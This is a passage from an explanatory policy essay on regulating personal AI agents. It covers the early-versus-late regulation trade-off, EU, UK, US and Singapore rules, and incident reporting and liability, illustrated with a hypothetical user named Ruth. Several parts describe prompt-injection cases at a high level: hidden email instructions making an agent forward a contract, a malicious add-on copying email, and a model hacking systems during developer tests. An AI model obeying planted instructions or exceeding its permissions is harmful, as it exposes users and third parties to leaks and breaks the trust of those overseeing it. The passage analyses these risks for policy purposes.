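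Supporters of early action reasonably reply to the argument from trial and error that people learn from errors they can see. Everyone knows when a plane has crashed, but Ruth had no reason to investigate when the agent hid her contract message. Evidence of such errors can therefore take a long time to emerge. A rule requiring logs and incident reports would produce evidence that an unregulated market might never provide.

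A rule can also avoid the mistake of choosing a particular defence by requiring a result, such as a maximum attack success rate, and leaving the method to the provider. This helps only if the test is good. The agent that CAISI attacked in early 2025 would have met a 15% limit in a test that used only known attacks, even though the best new attack usually succeeded. The rule would therefore have to require testing with new attacks, which costs more and makes results harder to compare.

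### What waiting could make permanent

The argument from option value can also support acting early, because waiting keeps the government's options open but takes away some of the victim's. Ruth can't take back a passport scan that has reached a stranger or make an employer forget her diagnosis. If the harm is harder to reverse than the rule, acting early preserves more choices than waiting.

Harm to outsiders strengthens the case for acting early. The trial and error Thierer describes works best when the people who take a risk also enjoy the benefits. Ruth accepted some risk in return for a convenient assistant, but Tom got nothing for having his marriage troubles in her agent's memory. Neither he nor the maintainer of the open-source project that Mythos 5 attacked could protect themselves by choosing a better product. Darapaneni and colleagues treat such harm as an externality, meaning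 that it falls on people outside the arrangement between provider and user. Economists generally accept externalities as a reason for government to step in, although they disagree about whether it should use rules or liability.

Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the fact cannot manage the risk of autonomous agents. Existing regulation assumes that a firm's staff can foresee and control what their technology will do. An agent chooses its own way to reach a goal, so a bank that uses one may be unable to do either. Reed and colleagues want regulators to take a more active role and to bring developers and other suppliers within the rules, while the firm that uses the agent remains primarily responsible. This conclusion is more notable because Microsoft funded the research and the proposal would give suppliers such as Microsoft more duties.

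*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a related proposal to design AI systems to obey the law and check that they do before release. Its proponents expect liability to fall short in high-stakes settings where violations are hard to detect or where legal immunity protects the wrongdoer. They would require certification mainly for high-risk uses such as government work. For other uses, lighter duties such as publishing test results or documenting safeguards might be enough. They too think combining early duties with later liability is the most promising approach.

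Product designs can also become permanent. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, fears a repeat of what happened with social media and search engines, which governments left unregulated for decades. He sees generative AI as the next step in the same development, so many of its risks are already familiar. He criticises the AI Act as too reactive because it concentrates on measurable risks. Abiri writes about public debate and trust in the media, so his argument applies to personal agents only by analogy, but the analogy is useful where a company's business depends on the data it collects, because a late rule would then threaten its income as well as its software.

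People who prefer to wait can answer that software is much easier to change than cars or cities. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and its customers didn't have to do anything. Anthropic switched off live web access for all its internal evaluations. If providers can repair millions of copies this quickly, Collingridge's second stage may be less of a problem for agents than it was for cars.

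This is true of individual flaws but less true of broad access to mail and files, because users build habits around that access and other companies build products on it. A provider that cut it back in an update could lose users to a rival that kept it, so each provider has a reason to wait for others to act first. A shared rule that applies before release removes this disadvantage for every provider it covers.

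The reply about outsiders is weaker. Liability could in theory make a provider pay for the harm it does to Tom, but he would first have to find out that it happened. Better detection and collective lawsuits could help more outsiders get compensation, but as long as few can, waiting mostly means learning about risks through harm to people who never agreed to take them.

### An invented comparison

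A calculation with invented figures shows when each choice is better. Suppose agents cause €20 million of harm a year for five years. The government could introduce a rule now that halves the harm and costs firms and officials €6 million a year. Or it could study the problem for two years and then introduce a better rule, which cuts the harm to €4 million a year and costs €4 million a year.

| Policy | Calculation (€ million) | Total over five years |
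|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 × 20 | 100 |
| Early rule, never revised | 5 × (10 + 6) | 80 |
| Wait two years, then the better rule | 2 × 20 + 3 × (4 + 4) | 64 |
| Early rule, replaced by the better one after two years | 2 × (10 + 6) + 3 × (4 + 4) | 56 |

If the government can never revise its first rule, it should wait, because the better rule more than makes up for two years of unrestricted harm. But with a delay of *d* years, total harm is 20*d* + 8(5 − *d*), which exceeds the flawed rule's total of 80 once *d* passes about 3.3 years. A legislature that expects to need two years but takes four would have done better with the flawed rule.

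If the government can revise the rule, acting early and improving the rule later costs the least. The last two policies in the table differ only in the first two years, when the early rule costs €6 million a year and prevents €10 million of harm. If the early rule targeted the wrong risk and prevented nothing, the total would be €76 million, and waiting would be better.

The most important assumption is that the government learns as fast under an early rule as it would by waiting. Thierer would dispute this, because a rule that keeps some agents off the market also prevents people from discovering how they fail. If the better rule took three years to develop under the early rule instead of two, both policies would cost 64. If it took longer than three, waiting would be the better policy. An early rule that required incident reports might instead speed up learning, which would favour acting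 early.

The example also assumes that replacing one rule with another costs nothing. In reality, firms would have to change their products and officials would have to write new guidance. If this cost more than €8 million, waiting would again be cheaper than revising an early rule. Waiting can have a similar cost if firms have to redesign products already on the market. If the redesign cost more than €16 million, waiting would be worse than even an early rule that is never revised.

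The example also counts every euro of harm equally, no matter when it occurs or who suffers it. It treats a leaked diagnosis like an overcharge that a bank can refund. Someone who gives more weight to permanent harm, or to harm to people like Tom, would put the yearly figure above €20 million and so estimate a higher cost for each year of waiting.

Much therefore depends on whether governments revise their rules. If the early rule might stay unchanged for all five years, its expected cost is 80 minus 24 times the probability of revision. Acting early then has a lower expected cost than waiting only if that probability is above two thirds. Revision may meet the kind of resistance that protects old technologies, since firms that have paid to comply with a rule may prefer to keep it, especially if it discourages new competitors.

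Collingridge's advice to make decisions easy to correct applies to laws as well as products. A legislature could state the goal in the law and let a regulator update the technical tests, which is faster than passing a new law but gives the regulator more power. It could also set an expiry date to force a review, but it may then fail to agree on a replacement. In the example, a rule that expired after two years without a replacement would bring the total to 92, which is worse than keeping the flawed rule.

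## Laws and standards that apply before release

The cheapest policy in the invented comparison was an early rule that the government later improved. The European Union has tried something similar with its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers amended the act in July 2026, before its heaviest duties had applied to anyone, but the main change to those duties was a delay.

Suppose the company behind Ruth's agent plans to launch it in the EU, Britain and the United States in December 2026. It trained the underlying model itself and offers the agent as a phone app. None of the three requires a government to approve such a product first, so the company mostly has to assess its own work and keep records of how it did so. In the EU, its duties start at different times:

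| EU law | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Data protection by design, and an assessment of risky uses of personal data | May 2018 |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Documentation, plus risk management for the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act: transparency | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
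| AI Act: high-risk uses on a fixed list | Risk management, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design and security updates | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | The same duties as for listed uses | 2 August 2028 |

### How the AI Act classifies Ruth's agent

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, that needs an outside safety check. It can also be high-risk because it is used in one of eight listed areas, including recruitment, education, essential services and the courts.

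Sorting mail and booking trips are not on the list of high-risk uses. The classification depends far more on the kind of decision a system is meant for than on the data it can access. A program that ranks job applicants from one spreadsheet is therefore normally high-risk, while an agent with access to a mailbox, a browser and a payment card may not be.

Whether the EU AI Act classes a general agent as high-risk depends on the agent's "intended purpose", which the act defines as the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent providers from avoiding the high-risk class by naming no particular use. A system presented as suitable for almost anything would count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excluded high-risk uses.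 A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent choosing between job applicants.

Ruth's provider can therefore either prepare for the high-risk duties or state clearly in all its materials that the agent is not for recruitment, credit decisions or other listed uses. The second option is probably much cheaper, and few people who want help with their inbox would mind. But the agent would then no longer count as high-risk, even though it would have the same access to Ruth's mail and money.

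The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the act. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, expected the final guidelines by the end of the year. It adds that under the draft, a provider can't avoid high-risk classification by dividing a job among several small models.

Providers also classify their own systems, which can be difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* cites an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% did not clearly fit any class. The study dates from 2023, when the act was still a draft, but some uses remain hard to classify. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's staff on the job counts as vocational education.

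A customer can change an agent's risk class after release. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, from the industry foundation AAIF, describes an agent that summarises documents until somebody connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. A company that did this with Ruth's agent would take on the provider's duties for the new use. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider would have to share documents and known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its product into a high-risk system.

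### Why the high-risk duties came late

If Ruth's agent were high-risk, its provider would have to manage risks throughout the agent's life, keep logs and let people oversee it. The act also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change the systems' behavior by exploiting weaknesses, a description that fits prompt injection.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment adopted in July, postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because technical standards were late. The act contains only general requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the standards are supposed to explain how to meet them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared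 in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

The delay also exempts high-risk systems that launch before the new dates until their design changes significantly, unless public authorities use them. If Ruth's provider launches in December 2026, its duties will depend largely on which later updates count as significant. A new payment tool probably should count, since it changes what an attacker can do, but the provider may describe it as routine.

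### Duties for the underlying model

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply. Every provider of such a model must document it and give useful information to companies that build on it. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy and use of tools can also determine whether it is classified as having systemic risk.

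The EU has a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the stricter duties. If Ruth's provider has signed it, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The provider notifies the Commission's AI Office when it expects a model in training to reach the threshold, which the act requires even of companies that haven't signed the code.
2. It writes a safety framework that describes how it will assess and reduce risks.
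3. It tests the model, including as part of an agent that uses tools over many steps. Outside experts take part in the assessment.
4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is too high, it restricts the model or holds it back.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later if it is acting in good faith.

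The framework also has to allocate responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could matter for agents because otherwise a product team that wants to launch may be the only group that knows how often test attacks succeeded.

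But the code is mainly about disasters. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but only those that could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market or society. A flaw that let one email empty millions of mailboxes might qualify, but an agent telling an airline about Ruth's illness would not, even if similar small leaks happened every day. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests are closer to what the code covers, since they involved hacking by a model that its developer did not control.

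The legal value of signing the code is disputed. *Regulating AI Agents* says that complying with the code creates a presumption that a provider meets the act's requirements. The European Parliament says that only formal standards can do this. The act's text supports Parliament's view, because it lets providers use a code to demonstrate compliance but mentions the presumption only for standards. Signing therefore helps a provider argue that it complies but does not settle the question. Companies can also comply in other ways, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

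In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand access to the most capable models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. METR, the evaluation group that investigated Anthropic's break-ins, has about 30 staff and focuses on the risks of agents. The Commission's unit has to cover far more, so it will probably rely heavily on the companies' own reports.

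### Data protection by design

The most useful duties already in force for Ruth's agent come from a law that predates it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) points out that providers must meet the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act at the same time as the AI Act.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design and by default. The company has to consider privacy when it designs the product, and the default settings may allow only the processing that each purpose needs. For example, if a user asks an assistant for a flight's booking reference, searching only the airline's messages fits this duty better than loading every email that mentions the destination. The law doesn't prescribe either design, so the company has to justify the one it chooses.

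Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. European regulators published nine warning signs in 2017 and advised that two are usually enough to require an assessment. Ruth's agent shows at least four: it handles private communications, works on a large scale, combines data from different sources and uses new technology.

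A good assessment would follow an email like Ruth's message to Tom through search, inference, storage and later use. It would also cover Tom, because the GDPR protects everyone whose data the company processes, whether or not they are customers. Ruth is exempt from the GDPR because she uses the agent for private purposes, but the company is not. If the assessment still shows a high risk after all planned safeguards, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and it can also stop the processing.

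The GDPR also requires companies to secure personal data appropriately and test that security regularly. This is probably the clearest duty in force in December 2026 to test Ruth's agent against prompt injection, since a hijacked agent can leak personal data. The law sets no minimum score, so a company could test only old attacks, which can badly understate the risk, and argue that its testing was adequate. The regulator might disagree, but it would usually see the assessment only if the company consulted it or something went wrong.

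### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. It covers Ruth's phone app and the servers that the company designed to run it. The Act would probably not cover an agent that people use only through a website, even if it had the same access to their mail.

Companies have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The design duties begin in December 2027, when products must have secure default settings, expose as little as possible to attackers and receive security updates, normally for at least five years. Companies must also keep a list of each product's software components. Such a list would have helped companies that did not know they were running LiteLLM, but it would not have stopped them from installing the infected version.

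The act also bars manufacturers from selling products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". Prompt injection is a known vulnerability that attackers can exploit, and no developer can rule it out for an agent that has to act on strangers' emails. A literal reading might therefore keep every such agent off the market. But the requirement depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so regulators are more likely to accept some remaining risk if the company has limited what a hijacked agent can do. This interpretation would favor designs like CaMeL or Progent, but it will remain uncertain until a regulator or court applies the rule.

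A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act's design duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is also exempt from the act, which could exclude many of the free tools that people connect to their agents.

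### Britain relies on existing law

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The DRCF's joint paper of March 2026 states that existing law applies to agents, and that an organisation stays responsible for complying with it however autonomously its agent acts. The paper discusses possible futures and does not set policy.

A single shopping assistant could involve all four of the regulators behind the paper:

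- The ICO applies data protection law. Britain kept the GDPR's duties on design and impact assessments, so Ruth's provider can reuse much of its EU work.
- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies consumer and competition law. It can also impose special requirements on the largest technology companies.
- The Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for customers, including when they use agents.
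- Ofcom covers online safety and communications networks.

The CMA published guidance on agents and consumer law in the same month. Under the guidance, businesses are as responsible for an agent that deals with their customers as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. This most clearly covers the hotel's booking agent. Ruth's own agent works for the customer, so the rules on what its provider promises her are more relevant. The regulators' joint paper mentions bans on misleading claims and unfair contract terms, and minimum standards of quality. A provider that advertises a "secure" agent should therefore be able to support the claim before launch.

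Britain's science and technology ministry published a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Under the code, developers should give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. This principle, called least privilege, addresses the access of Ruth's agent more directly than the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does.

British law is stricter about some other autonomous machines. Reed and colleagues note that self-driving vehicles need certification under a 2024 act that provides for something like a driving test. Such a test is easier to write for a car than for an agent, because people roughly agree on what a car should do on a road, while an agent chooses its own way to reach whatever goal its user sets. Reed and colleagues call this "solution autonomy".

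### Voluntary standards in the United States

No general US federal law requires a company to test an AI agent's security before releasing it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could bring a case against a company that makes false promises about security. This gives companies a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security.

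The federal government has instead concentrated on voluntary standards. CAISI, part of NIST, requested information on safeguards, on what model developers should tell companies that build agents on their models, and on which disclosures could help attackers if they became public. The response period closed on 9 March 2026. CAISI presents security as a condition for wider adoption and says the responses may inform technical guidelines.

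In February 2026, while that request was open, CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agent security and identity. CAISI has since published the lessons from the large attack competition and, in March, a report on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment. Companies don't have to follow these publications, but they can use them to design tests, and a court might one day treat them as evidence of good practice.

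### State laws and the dispute over pre-emption

State laws create some duties. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and release a report with each new model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has similar aims and was due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws focus on catastrophes. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the theft of Ruth's passport scan falls far below it.

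*Regulating AI Agents* argues that laws covering developers above a certain size have an advantage because regulators don't have to decide in advance what each system is for. But these two laws would place few duties on the company that made Ruth's agent if it were a small firm using somebody else's model.

California's privacy law fits personal agents better. Under rules in force since January 2026, a business that meets the law's size thresholds must assess the risks before it starts processing sensitive personal information. The law counts the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages as sensitive unless the business was the intended recipient. A large provider whose agent reads Ruth's mailbox would therefore seem to need an assessment before launch, much as it does in Europe.

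The company also has to consider whether these laws will remain in force, because national law can override state law on the same subject, which is called federal pre-emption. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to propose a national law that would override many of them.

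An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers have to comply with state duties unless an act of Congress or a court ruling removes them. *Regulating AI Agents* still treated the California and New York acts as current law in mid-2026. Supporters of pre-emption argue that dozens of different state laws would burden small companies most. Opponents reply that Congress has enacted no comparable national protection, so removing the state laws could leave only voluntary standards.

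### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore wrote guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents. It has four parts:

- Choose suitable tasks and limit the agent's autonomy, tools and data before it starts.
- Make people accountable, and define the points at which an agent needs human approval.
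- Use technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as tests before release and lists of permitted services.
- Give users the information and training they need to use the agent responsibly.

The first step for Ruth's agent would be to ask whether it needs both her mailbox and her payment card in the same session. The AI Act's classification does not cover this question. The framework also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. This bias would weaken the approvals the framework recommends.

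The main weakness is that a company under pressure to launch can skip any of these steps. The last part may also expect too much of users like Ruth.

### What developers disclose

If laws leave so much to developers, outsiders need to know how well developers test their agents. Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, and invited the developers to correct it. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, a document on a system's abilities and risks.

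A developer may test thoroughly without publishing the results, so these figures do not measure how safe the agents are. The index also predates many current products, and the EU and Californian reporting duties were new at the time of its research. But those duties mostly concern models, and reports on models can't replace results for agents. Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that works in one agent often fails in another built on the same model. Someone choosing an agent for their mailbox needs results for the whole product, including its tools and default permissions.

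### Whether these laws fit agents

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt accept that the AI Act covers agents. They object to classifications made in advance, and they also argue that the act treats AI as a fixed product that a provider can assess before sale. The risk from Ruth's agent can grow after release, for instance if the provider adds a browser or Ruth turns off approvals. Neither change necessarily alters the agent's intended purpose, so the legal duties can stay the same.

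They find a similar problem in the requirement that high-risk systems be accurate. Accuracy is easy to measure for a program that recognises images, because each image has a correct label, but a request such as "Sort my inbox" has no single correct result. An agent could also complete every task and still leak private facts, so a high accuracy score would be little evidence that it protects privacy.

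Another part of their critique is the "many-hands problem", in which knowledge is scattered among firms, as Reed and colleagues also describe. Under the act, these firms are supposed to pass on what they know, but documents written before release may leave out what matters in a particular setting. Independent developers who write tools for agents are often neither model providers nor system providers under the act. The developer of postmark-mcp, the add-on that secretly copied users' email, could have fallen outside both categories.

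Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, also want regulators to look beyond the model and shift oversight towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and the systems they use. Permission rules and approval steps operate at about this level, so it is a promising place to check whether an agent's access is reasonable.

The European Commission replies that existing definitions are broad enough for agents and that the code of practice already deals with autonomy and tool use. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt object to how the rules work, not to whether they apply, so this reply does not address their objection. A better reply is that parts of the system can change without a new act. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list and must review it every year. The code calls for methods that match the "state of the art", which changes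 as research advances. It therefore does not tie providers to a defence that attackers have already broken.

The 2026 amendment also reduces the many-hands problem for some large companies. The AI Office now supervises most agents made by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, so one authority can examine both the agent and the model. This helps with Ruth's provider, which trained its own model, but not with a small provider that rents a model and connects tools from ten independent developers.

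Lawmakers wrote the GDPR before anyone could buy an agent like Ruth's, yet its rules on design and impact assessments address her mailbox more directly than the AI Act does, because they apply to any use of personal data, whatever the technology. But such flexible duties leave companies unsure how much care is enough, which Kolstad and colleagues found can lead them to take too little. Enforcing them also requires regulators with the skill to recognise a weak test and the staff to look for one.

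Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt's most persuasive point is that a provider can meet the act's requirements by updating its risk assessment from time to time, even while its agent gains new tools every month. They suggest that regulators should continuously monitor how agents behave in practice. For Ruth's agent, regulators could regularly collect figures on blocked attacks, mistaken disclosures and newly added permissions, but they would have to do so without also collecting her mail.

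## Reporting, repair, liability and enforcement after harm

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt recommend that regulators monitor how agents behave in practice. To do this, regulators need people to notice failures and report them. Courts and providers depend on the same information.

Suppose Ruth's employer lets her connect her agent to her work email. A stranger sends her an email with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and forwards the stranger a draft contract. The contract contains the price her employer has offered, along with the client's home address and bank details. Someone now has to detect the leak, report it, fix the weakness, compensate the people harmed and decide whether to penalize any company.

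### Detection

Ruth sees nothing unusual, because a concealed attack leaves no trace in the agent's answer. The client may be the first person harmed, perhaps by a convincing fake invoice three weeks later, but has no reason to connect it with an agent.

An investigator could reconstruct the leak from a log that recorded:

- the tool call that sent the email, with its time, recipient and attachment
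- whether Ruth or the agent made the call, and whether she approved it
- the text in the context window at that moment, including the stranger's email
- the versions of the model and tools, and the permission settings

A record of the tool call alone would not show why the assistant sent the contract. Recording the context window would, but it means storing another copy of Ruth's mail, which someone could steal. Deleting logs after a month reduces that risk, but the client might not complain until after the logs are gone.

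Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that software can record an agent's activities automatically and in detail, which is rarely possible with a human assistant. Reviewing the records is harder, because agents work quickly and in large numbers, and some of their decisions are difficult to judge even afterwards. A provider can have a second AI system check the first, but the second has similar weaknesses, and people who trust it may do less checking themselves. Good records also don't guarantee a quick warning. For example, the Philadelphia police waited 81 days to hear about a false tip.

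### Reporting the flaw

If a security researcher finds a weakness before a criminal does, the usual procedure is coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the provider privately and gives it time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, before publishing the details. The flaw may then get a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue. Companies use the number to confirm they are discussing the same flaw, and software uses it to check automatically whether a computer is running an affected version.

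Only one of eight major AI incidents in early 2026 received a CVE number, according to a figure attributed to OWASP. The listing of the report on OWASP's website does not give this count. OWASP (2026) describes the report, which covers 1 January to 11 April, as not exhaustive, and eight selected cases are too few to establish a general rate.

Even if the count is right, companies did not necessarily hide seven flaws. A CVE number identifies a weakness in a particular product, while many incidents come from a stolen password, a careless setting or an agent that misread a vague request. Prompt injection also fits poorly in the CVE catalogue. EchoLeak got a number because Microsoft could close a specific route through Copilot, but every agent sometimes mistakes text it reads for instructions, and no update removes that general weakness.

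The gap still makes it harder to learn from incidents. An attack that works on Ruth's agent may also work on products from small companies that use weaker models. Without a shared identifier or another common record, those companies may not hear of it, or may read three news stories without realising they describe the same attack. A useful record for agents would need to list the tools and permissions involved as well as the software version.

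Voluntary databases fill part of the gap. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index, lists more than 7,000 entries and has a column for CVE numbers, while OWASP's round-up for April to June 2026 covers six selected cases. The difference mostly reflects what each collection includes, so neither count measures how common incidents are. OWASP (2025) says its round-ups draw on online sources and voluntary reports, and include researchers' discoveries as well as real attacks. Adding the quarterly reports together could also count some cases twice, because the first 2026 report covers cases up to 11 April and the second starts from 1 April.

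### Reporting the incident

Several EU laws require companies to report incidents, but they cover different companies and events:

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Does it cover the leaked contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller, to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware | Yes, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer, to national and EU cybersecurity bodies | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Probably, if the attacker exploited a flaw in the app |
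| AI Act: most capable models | The model's provider, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | Probably not, unless the harm is much wider |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | The system's provider, to a national authority | Normally 15 days, less for the gravest cases | No, because an ordinary mail agent is not high-risk |

The GDPR is the most useful of these for Ruth's client. Ruth's employer is probably the controller, since it decides why it uses the client's data. If the provider only processes the mail on the employer's behalf, it must tell the employer about a breach without undue delay. When a breach is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must also tell them directly. Bank details combined with a home address could well meet that test, and a warning would let the client look out for fake invoices. Britain kept the same 72-hour rule.

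The 72 hours begin when the controller becomes aware of the breach. European regulators interpret this as the point when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A company with poor logs may therefore learn of a leak months late and still meet the deadline. The GDPR's separate duty to secure data should discourage poor logging, but a regulator would first have to find out about it.

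The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents has applied to the most capable models since August 2025. The accompanying voluntary code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The reporting duty for high-risk systems will matter little before the main high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a leak of applicants' files from an AI recruitment agent could eventually count as a serious incident.

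### Repair

A provider that runs its agent on its own servers can repair every copy at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Once the provider understands the attack on Ruth, it can block the stranger's wording or require approval before the agent sends an attachment to a new address. Repair is slower for open-source agents such as OpenClaw because each user has to install the new version, and some never will.

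A quick patch helps less if detection was slow. Suppose a newsletter attack leaks files from another 1,000 users each day, the provider notices after 80 days, and the fix takes one more day. By then, about 81,000 people have had files leaked. Cutting the repair time from a day to an hour would protect fewer than 1,000 of them, while noticing the attack after eight days would protect 72,000.

A patch that blocks the stranger's exact wording may fail against a reworded email. Requiring approval for new addresses is more robust because it doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, but it makes Ruth's job slower.

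None of this gets the contract back. The client can change bank accounts, which is a nuisance but mostly works. They can't reasonably be expected to move house just because their address was exposed. Ruth's employer can revise its offer, but a competitor that has seen the price still knows roughly what the work costs.

### How agency law and negligence divide responsibility

The client may seek compensation from the stranger, Ruth, her employer or the provider. The agent can't pay, because it isn't a legal person.

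Agency law governs people who act on someone else's behalf, and Kolt warns against applying it mechanically to AI. In American law, a principal is liable for wrongs that an agent commits within its authority. That liability can depend on how much control the principal has over the agent, so an operator might escape it by controlling its software less. Kolt proposes looking instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Both criteria favor holding the provider liable, since it could change the agent's design and probably has more money than Ruth.

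English law seems less likely to reward a lack of control. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a draft statement on liability for AI in January 2026 and a final version in July. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It covers non-deliberate harm and does not bind the courts, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

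The final statement mostly keeps the draft's position that existing law can handle these disputes. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does, because vicarious liability is liability for another legal person's wrong. Ruth's employer could be vicariously liable if Ruth used the agent carelessly. If neither she nor anyone else was careless, the client needs a different kind of claim.

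| Possible defendant | Possible claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger | Fraud or misuse of confidential information | Finding someone who used a throwaway address, perhaps abroad |
| Ruth | Negligence, if she ignored a clear warning | Her employer normally answers for mistakes she makes at work |
| Her employer, the deployer | Breach of a promise to keep the contract confidential, or negligence | The promise may only require reasonable care |
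| The provider | Negligence towards the client, or a contract claim by the employer | Terms that limit liability, and the argument that the stranger caused the loss |

The UKJT expects contracts to settle most disputes among the companies that supply and use AI. Where no contract applies, a claimant can sue in negligence by proving that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take enough care, and so caused a foreseeable loss. English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant took responsibility for protecting the claimant from it, so a claim for money lost to a fake invoice could fail.

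Employers could face a fairly demanding standard of care. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT considers a professional likely to be negligent for putting a client's confidential information into an AI system that doesn't keep it secure, or for not overseeing what the system produces. Some organisations also have duties they can't pass on to others. A hospital could owe a patient compensation for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the hospital had taken all reasonable care. It could then try to recover some of the money from the developer.

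The developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed to liability because it can't foresee every use of the model. A company that builds a particular application on the model has a better idea of what could go wrong. Customers may hold that company liable, and its contract with the model supplier may exclude the supplier's liability. Ruth's provider can less easily argue that it couldn't foresee how the model would be used, because it made both the model and the mail agent.

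### When a stranger causes the harm

The provider's liability could depend on whether a court treats the leak as the agent's own action or the stranger's misuse. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) as saying that an AI's developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable if the AI causes harm by acting autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen that kind of action. If a bad actor misuses the AI, the UKJT considers the developer or deployer unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or they had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it.

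A prompt injection has features of both, because the agent sent the contract but a stranger tricked it into doing so. The client could argue that researchers have described such attacks since 2023, so the provider should have expected one and required approval for attachments. The provider could reply that it had several safeguards and that no known defence stops every attack. The client's argument seems stronger if a cheap, standard safeguard was missing, and weaker if the provider could only have prevented the attack by withdrawing a useful product. Legal IT Insider reports a firmer rule, that misuse by an independent bad actor breaks the link between the developer and the harm. The UKJT's own wording is less strict, which makes it easier for the client to argue that the link remains.

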